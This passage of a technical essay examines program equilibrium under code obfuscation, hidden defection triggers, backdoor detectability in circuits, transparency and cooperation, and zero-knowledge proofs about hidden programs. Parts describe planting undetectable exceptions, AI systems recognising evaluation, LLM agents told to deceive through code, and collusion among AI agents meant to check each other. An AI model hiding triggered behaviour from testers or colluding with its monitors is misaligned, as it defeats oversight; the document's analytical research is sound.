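In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player doesn't need an obfuscated part in her file, since the plain rule could simply cooperate. In a bargaining game, each player might want to put her own secret limit in the obfuscated part, and then the two files would differ. The players could agree to compare only the plain parts, as long as the plain code restricts what the obfuscated part can do. For example, the plain code could take a price from the obfuscated part and, if it lies outside the range from 40 to 80, move it into that range. Each player could then be sure that the other's price was in the range without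 knowing how it was chosen.

### A slowdown that multiplies

Obfuscation should least affect programs that only run their opponents. Cooper and colleagues say one advantage of running an opponent is that two programs that act the same get the same treatment, and they recommend this approach for opponents that are hard to interpret.

GroundedFairBot uses random numbers to decide whether to cooperate outright or copy its opponent's move in a trial run. A programmer might want an obfuscated version to generate them from a hidden key, so that nobody who runs it can choose them. But the program would then produce the same numbers whenever it received the same text. When two such programs meet, each runs the other on the same text over and over, so if neither cooperates outright the first time, neither ever will. If each cooperates outright with probability ε = 1%, this happens in 98% of pairings.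 The random numbers therefore have to come from outside the program, as they do in Cooper and colleagues' model.

A more serious problem is time. Suppose that obfuscation makes a program take *s* times as many steps, and that GroundedFairBot needs time *c* for its own work. If Ann obfuscates the whole program, her code also carries out the trial run of Bob's program, so every step of Bob's program takes *s* steps of hers. If Bob's program is obfuscated too, it slows down the run of Ann's program inside it by another factor of *s*, and so on down the chain. The average running time T therefore satisfies

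T = *s*(*c* + (1 − ε)T), which gives T = *sc*/(1 − *s*(1 − ε)).

This is finite only if *s*(1 − ε) is below 1. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of GroundedFairBot are in equilibrium only if ε is at most 2/3, so *s* must be below 3.

| ε | Average time in plain text | Average time at *s* = 1.5 | Average time is finite if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100*c* | infinite | 1.01 |
| 10% | 10*c* | infinite | 1.11 |
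| 50% | 2*c* | 6*c* | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.5*c* | 3*c* | 3 |

The limit of 3 comes from the payoffs. Deterring defection requires 1 − ε to be at least the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit to the other player, which here is 1/3. The slowdown must therefore be less than the benefit divided by the cost. If cooperating cost 1 and gave the other player 1,000, the players could tolerate a slowdown of almost 1,000. If only Ann obfuscates, every second program in the chain runs at normal speed, and the condition becomes *s*(1 − ε)² < 1. With the original payoffs, she can then tolerate a slowdown of almost 9.

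General-purpose obfuscators are far from these limits. In the 2017 measurement, the obfuscated version of a 31-gate circuit was nearly 12 gigabytes, and just reading it takes hundreds of millions of times as many steps as evaluating the original circuit.

Even with a large slowdown, the programs finish with probability 1, but some games take a very long time. Suppose *s* is 1,000, ε is 2/3 and *c* is a microsecond. Two thirds of the time, the program cooperates outright after a millisecond. A chain of two programs takes about a second, and a chain of three takes about 17 minutes. One game in 27 needs at least four programs and takes more than 11 days.

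### Leaving the loop in plain text

The slowdown only multiplies because obfuscated code carries out the trial run. Ann can instead obfuscate just the part of her program that chooses a move, which we can call the core, and leave the rest in plain text:

1. With probability ε, ask the core for its opening move and play it.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on the submitted text, directly on the computer.
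3. Give the result to the core and play the move it returns.

If the core's work takes time *d* in plain text, the average running time is now T = *c* + *sd* + (1 − ε)T, or (*c* + *sd*)/ε, which is finite for any slowdown *s*. With *s* at 1,000, ε at 1%, and *c* and *d* at a microsecond each, the programs take about a tenth of a second on average. Both players have to write their programs this way, because if Bob obfuscates his whole program, he slows down every run of Ann's program inside it, and the average is again finite only if *s*(1 − ε)² < 1.

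This layout hides less, since a reader can see the value of ε and that the program runs its opponent. She can also give the core any result she likes as input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the core needs only an opening move and a response to each of the opponent's two moves, so three queries reveal everything it does. In games with more players, Cooper and colleagues' programs choose a move from the whole history of earlier runs. After 100 steps with three players and two moves each, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible histories, so a core could contain a response that nobody would find by trying inputs.

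Cooper and colleagues' check for private random numbers also depends on this layout. The computer running a trial reports a breach if a program reads its private numbers. An obfuscated circuit typically reads every input it receives, including inputs that can't affect its output, so it would trigger the report even if its owner had done nothing wrong. Checking whether the private numbers affect the move would be fairer, but obfuscation can make that infeasible. If the plain code passes only the shared random numbers to the core, the core has no private numbers to read.

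The layout also makes it easier to store the results of trial runs, as the construction with shared random numbers requires. A program that does its trial runs inside obfuscated code can't share the stored results with the other programs. When plain code requests each run from the computer, the computer can store the result once and reuse it.

### Searching for proofs

In the theorem that two copies of DUPOC cooperate, each program checks every string of up to *k* characters. A reader with enough time to do this for a large *k* could also try every possible program with every random choice of the obfuscator until she finds a pair that produces the text in front of her. She would then have an unobfuscated program with the same behaviour. VBB and iO guarantee protection only against efficient readers, so obfuscation hides nothing about a program's behaviour from a reader who can run this search.

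The theorem's conclusion therefore survives obfuscation if *k* is large enough. A proof that an obfuscated program cooperates could go like this:

1. State the original program and the obfuscator's random choices.
2. Check step by step that the obfuscator turns that program into the submitted text.
3. Prove that the obfuscator always preserves behaviour.
4. Prove that the original program cooperates.

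The proof has to deal with every character of the submitted text. For the program of nearly 12 gigabytes, *k* would have to be more than 10 billion, and the number of strings to check would have more than a billion digits.

A practical DUPOC needs a quicker way to find proofs. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs begin their search with the proof that two copies of DUPOC cooperate, they find it in a fraction of a second. But that proof is about plain DUPOC, so it doesn't apply to an obfuscated copy.

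An efficient reader can still prove some things about obfuscated code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a successful run of a program is a proof of what the program does. If Ann submits an obfuscated program that always cooperates, Bob's DUPOC can run it, record the steps as a proof, and cooperate. This doesn't work if Ann's program is an obfuscated DUPOC, because running it means carrying out its entire search. Löb's theorem makes it possible to reason about what the search would find without running it, but only for a reader who knows that the program contains a search.

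Ann can't help Bob by writing her original program clearly before she obfuscates it. By the iO property, any efficient proof search finds a proof of cooperation about equally often in the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. Once obfuscated, a well-organised program is therefore as hard to prove things about as its most tangled equivalent. VBB limits the search even further, because a simulator that can only run the program has to do about as well. An efficient DUPOC will therefore defect against an obfuscated DUPOC unless Ann supplies a proof herself. She could publish her original program and the random choices used to obfuscate it, but then she wouldn't be hiding anything.

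When a proof search fails, a program plays its default move, so obfuscation makes that default more important. CUPOD, Critch and colleagues' counterpart to DUPOC, cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

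Obfuscation makes CUPOD easier to exploit. Suppose Ann's program does a long, pointless calculation and then defects. If the code is readable, a short proof that Ann defects can skip the calculation, because its result makes no difference. If obfuscation hides this, Bob's CUPOD has to run the whole calculation to establish that Ann defects. If that takes more steps than its proof search allows, it cooperates and gets −1.

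CUPOD also loses to plain DUPOC. Critch and colleagues conjectured this but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a proof system in which cooperating and defecting are interchangeable symbols, so swapping the two throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. CUPOD is DUPOC with the symbols swapped, so when they play each other with the same limit, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates, while CUPOD defected because of its own proof. The system proves only true statements, so both searches must fail. DUPOC then defects by default and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1.

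### Treating unreadable code as defection

The cooperative equilibria remain equilibria when players are allowed to submit obfuscated programs, because the equilibrium proofs for CliqueBot, DUPOC and GroundedFairBot already cover every program that a player might submit instead. Nobody can exploit DUPOC with obfuscated code, even if DUPOC uses an efficient search that misses many proofs, because it defects when it finds no proof.

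DUPOC in effect treats code it can't read as code that defects. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued, similarly, that buyers will take a seller's silence as bad news if she could have proved the quality of her goods.

Suppose quality ranges from 1 to 10, each level is equally likely, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If no seller proves her quality, buyers pay 5.5, so sellers with a quality of 6 or more do better by proving it. Buyers then know that the remaining sellers have a quality between 1 and 5 and pay them 3, so sellers with a quality of 4 or 5 prove it too. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain by proving her quality.

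The argument is even simpler in a program game because Ann chooses her program's move, whereas a seller with good goods can't make them worse after deciding to keep quiet. If Bob's program responds in the same way to all unreadable code, Ann's best unreadable program is one that defects. Bob should expect that, so his program should defect against unreadable code.

A player can also refuse to show any code. Critch and colleagues note that an earlier model by Kalai and others lets the designers choose whether to reveal their programs. Oesterheld told Filan that someone could deploy an AI system without saying anything about how it works, and that the effects of program equilibrium would disappear. Obfuscated code is more useful to an opponent than no code, since he can run it. A rule against unreadable code makes no use of this, and could reject a program that cooperates in every run. Oesterheld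 said that the approaches people find more robust depend more on what a program does than on how it is written.

### When hiding isn't a sign of bad intentions

The argument about silent sellers assumes that proving quality costs nothing. If it costs 2 in the example above, only sellers with higher-quality goods have a reason to do it. Buyers still pay silent sellers 3, so a seller with a quality of 6 gains by proving it, since she gets 6 − 2 = 4. A seller with a quality of 5 gets 3 either way, and those below her do better by staying silent, so silence no longer means that the goods are the worst possible.

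Showing readable code can also hurt a player, since it might reveal a firm's trading method or the lowest price it will accept. If showing readable code lowers Ann's payoff by more than the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation, she would rather submit unreadable code and get 0. If Bob's program defects against all unreadable code, both players miss out on cooperation, even if Ann's program would have cooperated.

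Bob might therefore want his program to cooperate with unreadable code, even though that code might defect. Suppose a fraction *h* of unreadable programs cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them, and the rest always defect. If Bob's program cooperates with unreadable code, he gets 2*h* − (1 − *h*) = 3*h* − 1 on average. If it defects, he gets 0, so cooperating is better if *h* is above one third.

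Duclaux and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that works this way. It receives a list of programs the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each, and adds up the probabilities of those it can prove will cooperate. If the total reaches a chosen threshold, it cooperates. They point out that, unlike DUPOC, this program can be exploited, because the real opponent may not be one of the cooperative programs on the list. The fraction *h* is also unlikely to stay high unless something outside the game discourages defection, because anyone with a cooperative but unreadable program could get 3 instead of 2 by replacing it with an unreadable one that defects.

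Some players would be willing to show their secrets to an opponent who does the same. Cooper and colleagues discuss a 2023 construction by DiGiovanni and Clifton for a similar case, in which players can credibly disclose private information. Each program runs the others and keeps to the agreement if they do. So that the programs finish, a shared random device stops all programs at the same depth in the chain of simulations together. This could help two firms that would each open their records if the other did. It doesn't help a seller who would lose more by revealing her lowest price than she would gain from learning the buyer's highest.

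### Code that only looks readable

A rule against unreadable code also requires the reader to recognise such code. A buyer can see when a seller has disclosed nothing, but an opponent may not notice that part of a readable program is misleading.

Language models can predict what a program will do fairly well even when its code is lightly obfuscated. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% of the time after a tool had replaced all the names in it with meaningless strings. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 Nano, a smaller model that reasoned step by step, fell from 82.2% to 68.9%. Replacing names is only a mild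 form of obfuscation, and the researchers answered the same question themselves by running the strategies.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Each agent read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some agents were told to deceive their opponents where it helped, including through how they presented their code. These agents did not do much better than their opponents in either of the two games tested. But their opponents could respond to a trick in the next round, which isn't possible when players submit a program only once.

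Properly obfuscated code is easy to spot today because it is so large, but a smaller version could pass for data. An otherwise readable program might contain an obfuscated circuit stored as a long table of numbers, which its author describes as settings. Bob could reject any program that contains data he can't interpret, but that would exclude every program that uses a neural network.

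## Changes of behaviour that the reader cannot detect

A program can only punish a defection that it detects. CliqueBot detects any change in its opponent's text, and DUPOC defects whenever it fails to prove that its opponent will cooperate. But a program that has less information about its opponent, or can't analyse the code it reads, may miss a defection. Duclaux and colleagues built a model in which they could prove how this affects cooperation.

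### Programs that receive a belief

In this model, both players choose a program from the same finite list, which they both know. Each program receives a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief gives each program on the list a probability of being the one the opponent submitted. A transparency map determines these beliefs by specifying, for each program Ann might submit, the belief that Bob's program receives.

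If the belief that Bob's program receives always puts probability 1 on the program Ann submitted, the result is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever Ann submits, it gives no information about her program, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. A map from programs to beliefs that lies between these extremes might describe an opponent that Bob can only query, or one about which he knows only who made it. Earlier work took the amount of transparency as given, but Duclaux and colleagues let a designer choose it.

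### When a change leaves no trace

Ann has undetectable deviations if, for every program she might submit, every belief it might receive and every possible move, the list contains a program that

1. gives Bob's program the same belief as the original, and
2. makes that move when it receives that belief.

Suppose two companies each sell two programs, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. If Bob's program receives only the name of the company that made Ann's program, Ann can switch from that company's cooperating program to its defecting one without Bob's program detecting the change.

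Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria, in which neither player randomises over programs, lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

1. Take any pure program equilibrium, and let *a* and *b* be the moves that Ann's and Bob's programs make. Let *x* be Ann's best reply to *b* in the ordinary game.
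2. The list contains a program that looks the same to Bob's program as Ann's does, and that plays *x* on the belief Ann's program receives.
3. If Ann submits it, Bob's program receives the same belief as before and still plays *b*. The belief about Bob's program hasn't changed either, so Ann's new program plays *x*.
4. Ann can't gain by switching, because she is in equilibrium, so *a* must be as good a reply to *b* as *x* is. The same argument applies to Bob, so *a* and *b* form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

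The players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium by submitting programs that always make the equilibrium moves. Changing one program does not change the opponent's move, so neither player can earn more by submitting a different program.

The condition limits how finely a program can distinguish between opponents. Every group of programs that Bob's program can't tell apart must contain at least one program for each move, so eight programs and two moves allow at most four groups. Under full transparency, each of the eight programs forms its own group, so every deviation is detectable and the theorem doesn't apply.

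Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, in which Bob sees only how Ann's program behaves on a set of test inputs. She can change what it does on every other input without his noticing. Testing therefore deters her only if her program can't distinguish the real game's inputs from the test inputs. They compare this to the problem of AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

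### What the real game supplies

In a program game, if Ann's program takes only Bob's code as input and uses no random numbers, Bob's program can run it on that code and see the move it will make. Obfuscation can't hide this move, because it preserves behaviour. Bob's program only needs enough time, and a way to avoid an endless chain of simulations if Ann's program also runs his.

This changes if Ann's program receives something in the real game that Bob can't reproduce. The following cases apply Duclaux and colleagues' definition to obfuscated programs and are inferences, not published results.

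Suppose a referee will give Ann's program a secret 128-bit token when the real game starts. Before the game, the referee applies a one-way permutation to the token and publishes the result so that programs can recognise the token. Ann's program stores this result and cooperates unless it receives the right token, in which case it defects. Bob has no token to supply in a trial run, so he only sees Ann's program cooperate. He would see the check in readable code, but obfuscation might hide it. But if Bob's program received the same token during the game, it could run Ann's program with that token and see the defection.

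A clock is easier to reproduce. If Ann's program defects at one particular second of the day, Bob can find out by trying all 86,400 seconds. A clock that counts nanoseconds has more than 86 trillion readings a day, which may be too many to try if obfuscation has made the program slow.

Fair private random numbers don't help Ann in the same way. A program that defects on only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible strings will almost never defect, either in trial runs or in the real game. One that defects half the time will defect in about half of the trial runs, so Bob can estimate how often it defects, although he can't predict its next move. But if Ann can choose the "random" numbers for the real game, she can use the string that triggers defection as a token.

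The referee can prevent all this by giving each program no input except the opponent's code. Random numbers that both programs receive are also safe, because Bob's program can supply them in its trial runs.

### Whether one exception shows in the text

The iO guarantee covers programs that behave identically, so it doesn't directly apply to Ann's program and a version that always cooperates. *On Extractability Obfuscation* (Boyle, Chung and Pass, 2014) proved that iO still protects some programs that differ. Suppose two programs of the same size give different outputs on only polynomially many inputs. If an efficient reader can tell their obfuscated versions apart, then an efficient algorithm given both unobfuscated programs can find an input on which they differ. So if finding such an input is infeasible, no efficient reader can tell the obfuscated versions apart. In Ann's case, finding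 the input would mean inverting the one-way permutation.

Ann has to limit the number of exceptions. Her program's input consists of the opponent's code and the token, so a program that defected against everyone when given the right token would have one exception for every possible opponent. If she knows which program Bob will submit, as she would when deciding whether to deviate from an equilibrium, she needs only one.

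The proof uses a binary search. Suppose the inputs are 128 bits long and the two programs differ on exactly one unknown input:

1. Write a hybrid program that follows the first program on the lower half of the inputs and the second on the upper half.
2. The hybrid behaves identically to one of the two original programs, so by the iO property the reader can't tell it apart from that one.
3. She can therefore tell the hybrid apart from the other one. Running her method on many fresh obfuscations shows which of the two this is, and so which half contains the differing input.
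4. Repeat with the remaining half. After 128 rounds, only one input is left.

If there are several exceptions, both halves may contain some, and the reader's advantage may be split between them. Suppose her advantage starts at 10 percentage points and there are 100 exceptions, or 0.1 points per exception. At least one half retains about that much advantage per exception, however the exceptions divide. The search follows every half where the advantage is still large enough, and drops halves with no exceptions because her advantage there is negligible. It never has to follow more than 100 halves at a time, so it needs at most about 12,800 hybrids.

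This fails when there are more than polynomially many exceptions. Each one might then add only a negligible amount to the reader's advantage, so no single step would reveal anything. Boyle and colleagues leave open whether iO covers this case. An obfuscator that covers it is called an extractability obfuscator. Barak and colleagues had already proposed nearly the same idea, called differing-inputs obfuscation. Cryptographers have since found reasons to doubt that such an obfuscator can exist for all programs if the reader has side information.

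Ann can undermine cooperation with one well-hidden exception that makes her program defect against Bob's. If Bob's program is efficient and would cooperate with an obfuscated program that always cooperates, it will almost always cooperate with Ann's too, and she gets 3 instead of 2. Even if it detected the exception a quarter of the time, she would average 2.25. The theorem about undetectable deviations requires identical beliefs, but Ann gains from any deviation that Bob's program detects less than a third of the time.

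Bob's program is still safe if it insists on an agreed file or defects against all code it can't read.

### Recognising the input when it arrives

Even if Bob can't find the token beforehand, the referee could examine each input before letting Ann's program act on it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can recognise an input that triggers hidden behaviour. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

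1. The attacker chooses a function *f* with yes-or-no outputs from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from this distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger but agree with *f* on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* and a random input, or *f*\* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. She can read the function's code and see its outputs on random examples.

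The attacker must choose *f* before learning the trigger. Otherwise, he could start with a function that has an exception at the trigger and remove it. For example, *f* could be a lock that opens only for the trigger, and *f*\* a lock that opens only for some other string. The defender would then almost always see a lock and a random string that doesn't open it, and could only guess whether the function had been changed.

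A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class, and not otherwise. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for locks that each open for one string, since no such lock opens for two strings.

She wins by learning how the function ought to behave. She takes about 1/(5ε) random examples, few enough that the chance of any being an exception is at most one in five. She uses them to predict the answer on the input she received, repeats this with new examples, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, she concludes that the input is the trigger. With a VC dimension of 10 and ε of one in a million, she uses about 200,000 examples per prediction and is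 wrong at most about 0.015% of the time.

The general prediction method takes exponential time, but if a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead and defend the class efficiently.

If iO and one-way functions exist, however, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for circuits of polynomial size, even when the two circuits differ on a single input. The attacker uses the punctured keys that Waters and Sahai used to hide an encryption key. His *f* is an obfuscated circuit that computes a keyed function with one output bit. His *f*\* contains a key that doesn't work at the trigger, and the opposite of the correct bit for that input. The defender can run *f*\* on the trigger, but the correct bit looks random to her, so she can't tell that the answer is wrong. Anyone with the original key could compute the correct bit and notice the error.

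This attack works because the function's ordinary outputs look random. If Ann's program otherwise always cooperates, a referee who sees it defect knows it has reached the exception. A bargaining program whose offers vary widely from one customer to the next would be harder to monitor.

Some kinds of program, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the bits it reads. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and the original and altered trees may differ on at most a fraction ε = 1/2⁶⁰ of inputs. A random input reaches a particular endpoint after *k* bits with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the original tree reads 30 or more bits with probability less than one in a million. The two trees give different answers on the trigger, so they also differ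 on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits they read from it. If they read *k*₁ and *k*₂ bits, these inputs make up at least 1/2^(*k*₁+*k*₂) of all inputs, so *k*₁ + *k*₂ must be at least 60. The original tree almost certainly reads fewer than 30 bits of the trigger, so the altered one must read more than 30. The defender therefore rejects any input on which the tree reads 30 or more bits.

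No one knows whether efficient defenders exist for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. One idea is to look for gates that receive combinations of inputs they would rarely receive if the circuit's input were random. Thomas Read found a formula that is an obstacle to this approach. It differs from a much simpler formula on a single input, but each of its gates receives every combination of inputs with probability at least 1/8 when the formula's input is random.

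Results of this kind mean that no efficient inspection method is guaranteed in general to catch every hidden exception in a trained neural network. Christiano and colleagues think, however, that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction used in their proof.

### Cooperation at different levels of transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes as programs learn more about each other. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the one used here. Of their eight programs, two always play a fixed move, two are DUPOC and CUPOD, and four run their opponent against fixed programs. For example, one runs its opponent against a program that always cooperates, then copies the opponent's move.

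All eight programs use the threshold rule described earlier for DUPOC. They cooperate if the opponents they would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the caution.

The beliefs give more probability to programs that resemble the real opponent. In one set of beliefs, resemblance depends on behaviour, measured by the number of opponents on the list against which two programs make different moves. In the other, it depends on code, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's.

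To compare the two, Duclaux and colleagues define the transparency level *t* as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. For example, if the opponent is equally likely to be any of eight programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, and a signal that leaves 1.5 bits on average has a *t* of 0.5.

They listed all the equilibria, including those in which players randomise over programs. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At full transparency, mutual cooperation is certain in some equilibria, has probability 11/18 in one, and never happens in the rest. All 1,000 simulated populations started from random mixtures and reached full cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DUPOC with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

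With less transparency, full cooperation appears abruptly. At a caution of 0.8 and with behavioural beliefs, there is only mutual defection at *t* = 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more transparency:

| Caution α | Lowest *t* with full cooperation, beliefs based on behaviour | Lowest *t* with full cooperation, beliefs based on code |
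|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population settled there once transparency was high enough for full cooperation. Below that level, almost all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred with behavioural beliefs, at *t* = 0.03 for a caution of 0.7, *t* = 0.13 to 0.15 for a caution of 0.8, and *t* = 0.34 to 0.37 for a caution of 0.9. These populations cycled among four programs, and mutual cooperation averaged about 20%.

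For any *t* above 0, the real opponent is always the program with the highest probability, so a change of program always alters the opponent's belief. The condition of the theorem about undetectable deviations therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't explain why cooperation is absent below these thresholds. The opponent punishes a change only if it alters the belief enough to move the total across α. At a caution of 1, a program cooperates only if it would cooperate with every program that has a positive probability, and full cooperation requires complete transparency.

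The thresholds also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. DUPOC's moves against two other programs depend on whether it can prove, within its length limit, that another search of about the same length fails. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist, and the results above assume that they don't. If they do, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but for more cautious programs it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

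A more informative belief makes deviations easier to notice, but it also changes what the programs do, and Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that more transparency always helps. None of the eight programs contains a hidden exception, so the experiment tests programs that have only a vague idea of their opponent, not code that conceals a defection. The researchers are mainly concerned with AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Mutual cooperation between such agents would be collusion, so a designer might want to limit what they can learn about one another.

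### One number instead of the code

Oesterheld and four colleagues gave programs even less information in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). Each program bases its move on a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A typical program cooperates if the difference is at most some threshold and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program receive a difference of 0 and cooperate. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the difference rises above the threshold and the other program defects too.

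They also prove that any equilibrium outcome not found in the ordinary game must depend on the moves both programs make against similar opponents. The proof assumes, roughly, that a player can always make her program look very different from her opponent's, whatever it does. In equilibrium, each player must therefore get at least what she would get by looking different and playing her best reply to the move her opponent makes against dissimilar programs. So if either player's equilibrium move is the one her program makes against dissimilar opponents, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

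The effect of obfuscation on similarity depends on how similarity is measured. If the measure compares the programs' text, two separately obfuscated copies of one program look very different, so they defect against each other. If it compares behaviour on typical inputs, the copies look identical and cooperate, but Ann's program also looks identical to them despite its secret exception.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines similarity as the probability *b* that, when one player changes her strategy, the other makes the same change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection then gets 3 with probability 1 − *b* and 0 with probability *b*. She gains nothing if 3(1 − *b*) is at most the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation, so cooperation is stable when *b* is at least 1/3. GroundedFairBot likewise has to copy its opponent at least a third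 of the time. But the paper also describes a symmetric two-player game that has no stable outcome of this kind for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1, although every finite game has one at *b* = 0 if players can randomise.

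## Proving one fact about a program while hiding the rest

The owner of an obfuscated DUPOC needs to prove that it will cooperate without publishing the original code. A seller may likewise want to show that her program accepts any offer of 80 or more without showing that it would accept 62. Cryptographic tools let both of them prove one statement about a hidden program while revealing nothing else about it.

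### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment lets Ann fix her choice of program without revealing it. She adds a long random string to the program's text, applies a cryptographic hash function to the combined text, and publishes the resulting short hash. She can open the commitment later by revealing the text and the string, so that anyone can recompute the hash. Ann can't switch to another program, because finding a second text with the same hash is infeasible. Without the random string, Bob could guess likely programs and check them against the hash.

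A zero-knowledge proof convinces Bob that a statement is true and tells him nothing more. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in the 1980s how to give one for any problem in NP. Suppose Ann wants to prove that she can colour a certain map with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ:

1. Ann swaps the three colours around at random and commits to the colour of each region separately.
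2. Bob picks two neighbouring regions.
3. Ann opens those two commitments, and Bob checks that the colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, and Ann swaps the colours afresh each time.

If the map has 100 borders and Ann has no valid colouring, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/100 in each round, so her chance of getting through 2,000 rounds is at most about 2 in a billion. If she does have one, Bob learns nothing about it, because in each round he sees only two different colours picked at random, which he could have picked himself.

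Finding such a colouring is NP-complete, so Ann can translate any statement whose solution can be checked efficiently into a map. "I know a program that matches this commitment and has this property" is such a statement if the property is easy to check. Modern proofs are much shorter, and many don't need Bob to take part, because a hash function replaces his choices. *zk-Agreements* (2025) applies these proofs to contracts, so that a party can prove that a public outcome complies with secret terms without revealing them.

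### A program with a hidden tolerance

The following example is invented for illustration. Ann's program receives Bob's code, but Bob's program receives only Ann's commitment and proof. Her program runs Bob's ten times on the commitment and proof, with fresh random numbers each time, and cooperates if at least *k* of the runs end in cooperation. She publishes all of this except the value of *k*, which is 7. Bob's program can't run hers, so the two programs can't keep running each other forever.

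Ann has a reason to hide *k*. With the payoffs used earlier, if Bob knew that *k* was 7, his best plan would be to defect about 9% of the time. He would pass in 99% of games and average 2.06 instead of 2, while Ann would average 1.74. If *k* were 10, the same plan would give him an average of only 0.26.

Bob still needs to know that Ann's program will cooperate with him if his own cooperates in all ten runs. That is true if *k* is at most 10. Ann can prove this with commitments of the form *g*ᵏ*h*ʳ, where *r* is random, and *g* and *h* are public elements of a group in which nobody can work out which power of *g* equals *h*:

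1. She publishes a commitment to 7.
2. She writes the difference 10 − 7 = 3 as four bits, 0011, and commits to each bit.
3. She proves that each of these commitments contains 0 or 1. A commitment to 0 is a power of *h*, and a commitment to 1 is *g* times a power of *h*. A short zero-knowledge proof shows that she knows the exponent of *h* in one of these two cases, without showing which.
4. Bob raises the four bit commitments to the powers 8, 4, 2 and 1 and multiplies them all with the commitment to 7. The hidden numbers add up to 7 + 3 = 10, so the product is *g*¹⁰ times a power of *h*. Ann reveals only the exponent of that *h*, and Bob checks the product.

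If *k* were 11, she would need four bits that add up to −1. Bob's program checks the proof, cooperates, and passes all ten runs, and both players get 2.

### Statements about every possible run

Ann's proof was short because Bob could read everything except one number. If the whole program is secret, how hard the proof is depends on the claim. To prove that a program sometimes does something, Ann only needs to know one run in which it does. *Cheesecloth* (2023) uses this to prove that a public program has a security flaw without revealing the flaw or how to trigger it. But no single run shows that a program always cooperates, so for that claim Ann needs a formal argument that covers every run. She then has to prove in zero knowledge that the argument is about her committed program.

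Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, do this for systems that move between states, such as a program that sets up a network connection and must not wait forever for a reply. The method has three steps:

1. The owner commits to the system.
2. She publishes a certificate, which gives each state a number. The number must never rise during a run, and it must fall whenever an event occurs that would have to recur forever for the system to break its specification. A whole number can't keep falling below zero, so the system can't break it.
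3. Anyone can work out from the certificate which moves between states would violate these rules. The owner proves in zero knowledge that her committed system contains none of them.

Within two hours, the prototype could handle systems of any structure with up to about 4,000 states, or 12 bits of memory. A second method reached about 2 million states, but only for systems written as simple linear rules. The first method's proof is tiny whatever the system's size, but the work of producing it grows with the square of the number of states.

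Berrang and colleagues warn that the public statement being proved can itself reveal the secret. A seller who proves that her lowest price is between 60 and 63 has nearly revealed that price, however good the cryptography. They leave open how to choose specifications and certificates that avoid this.

*Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) presents a system for proving that two hidden text patterns match exactly the same strings. A player whose program was simple enough to write as such a pattern could use this system to show that a new version behaves the same as the one she committed to.

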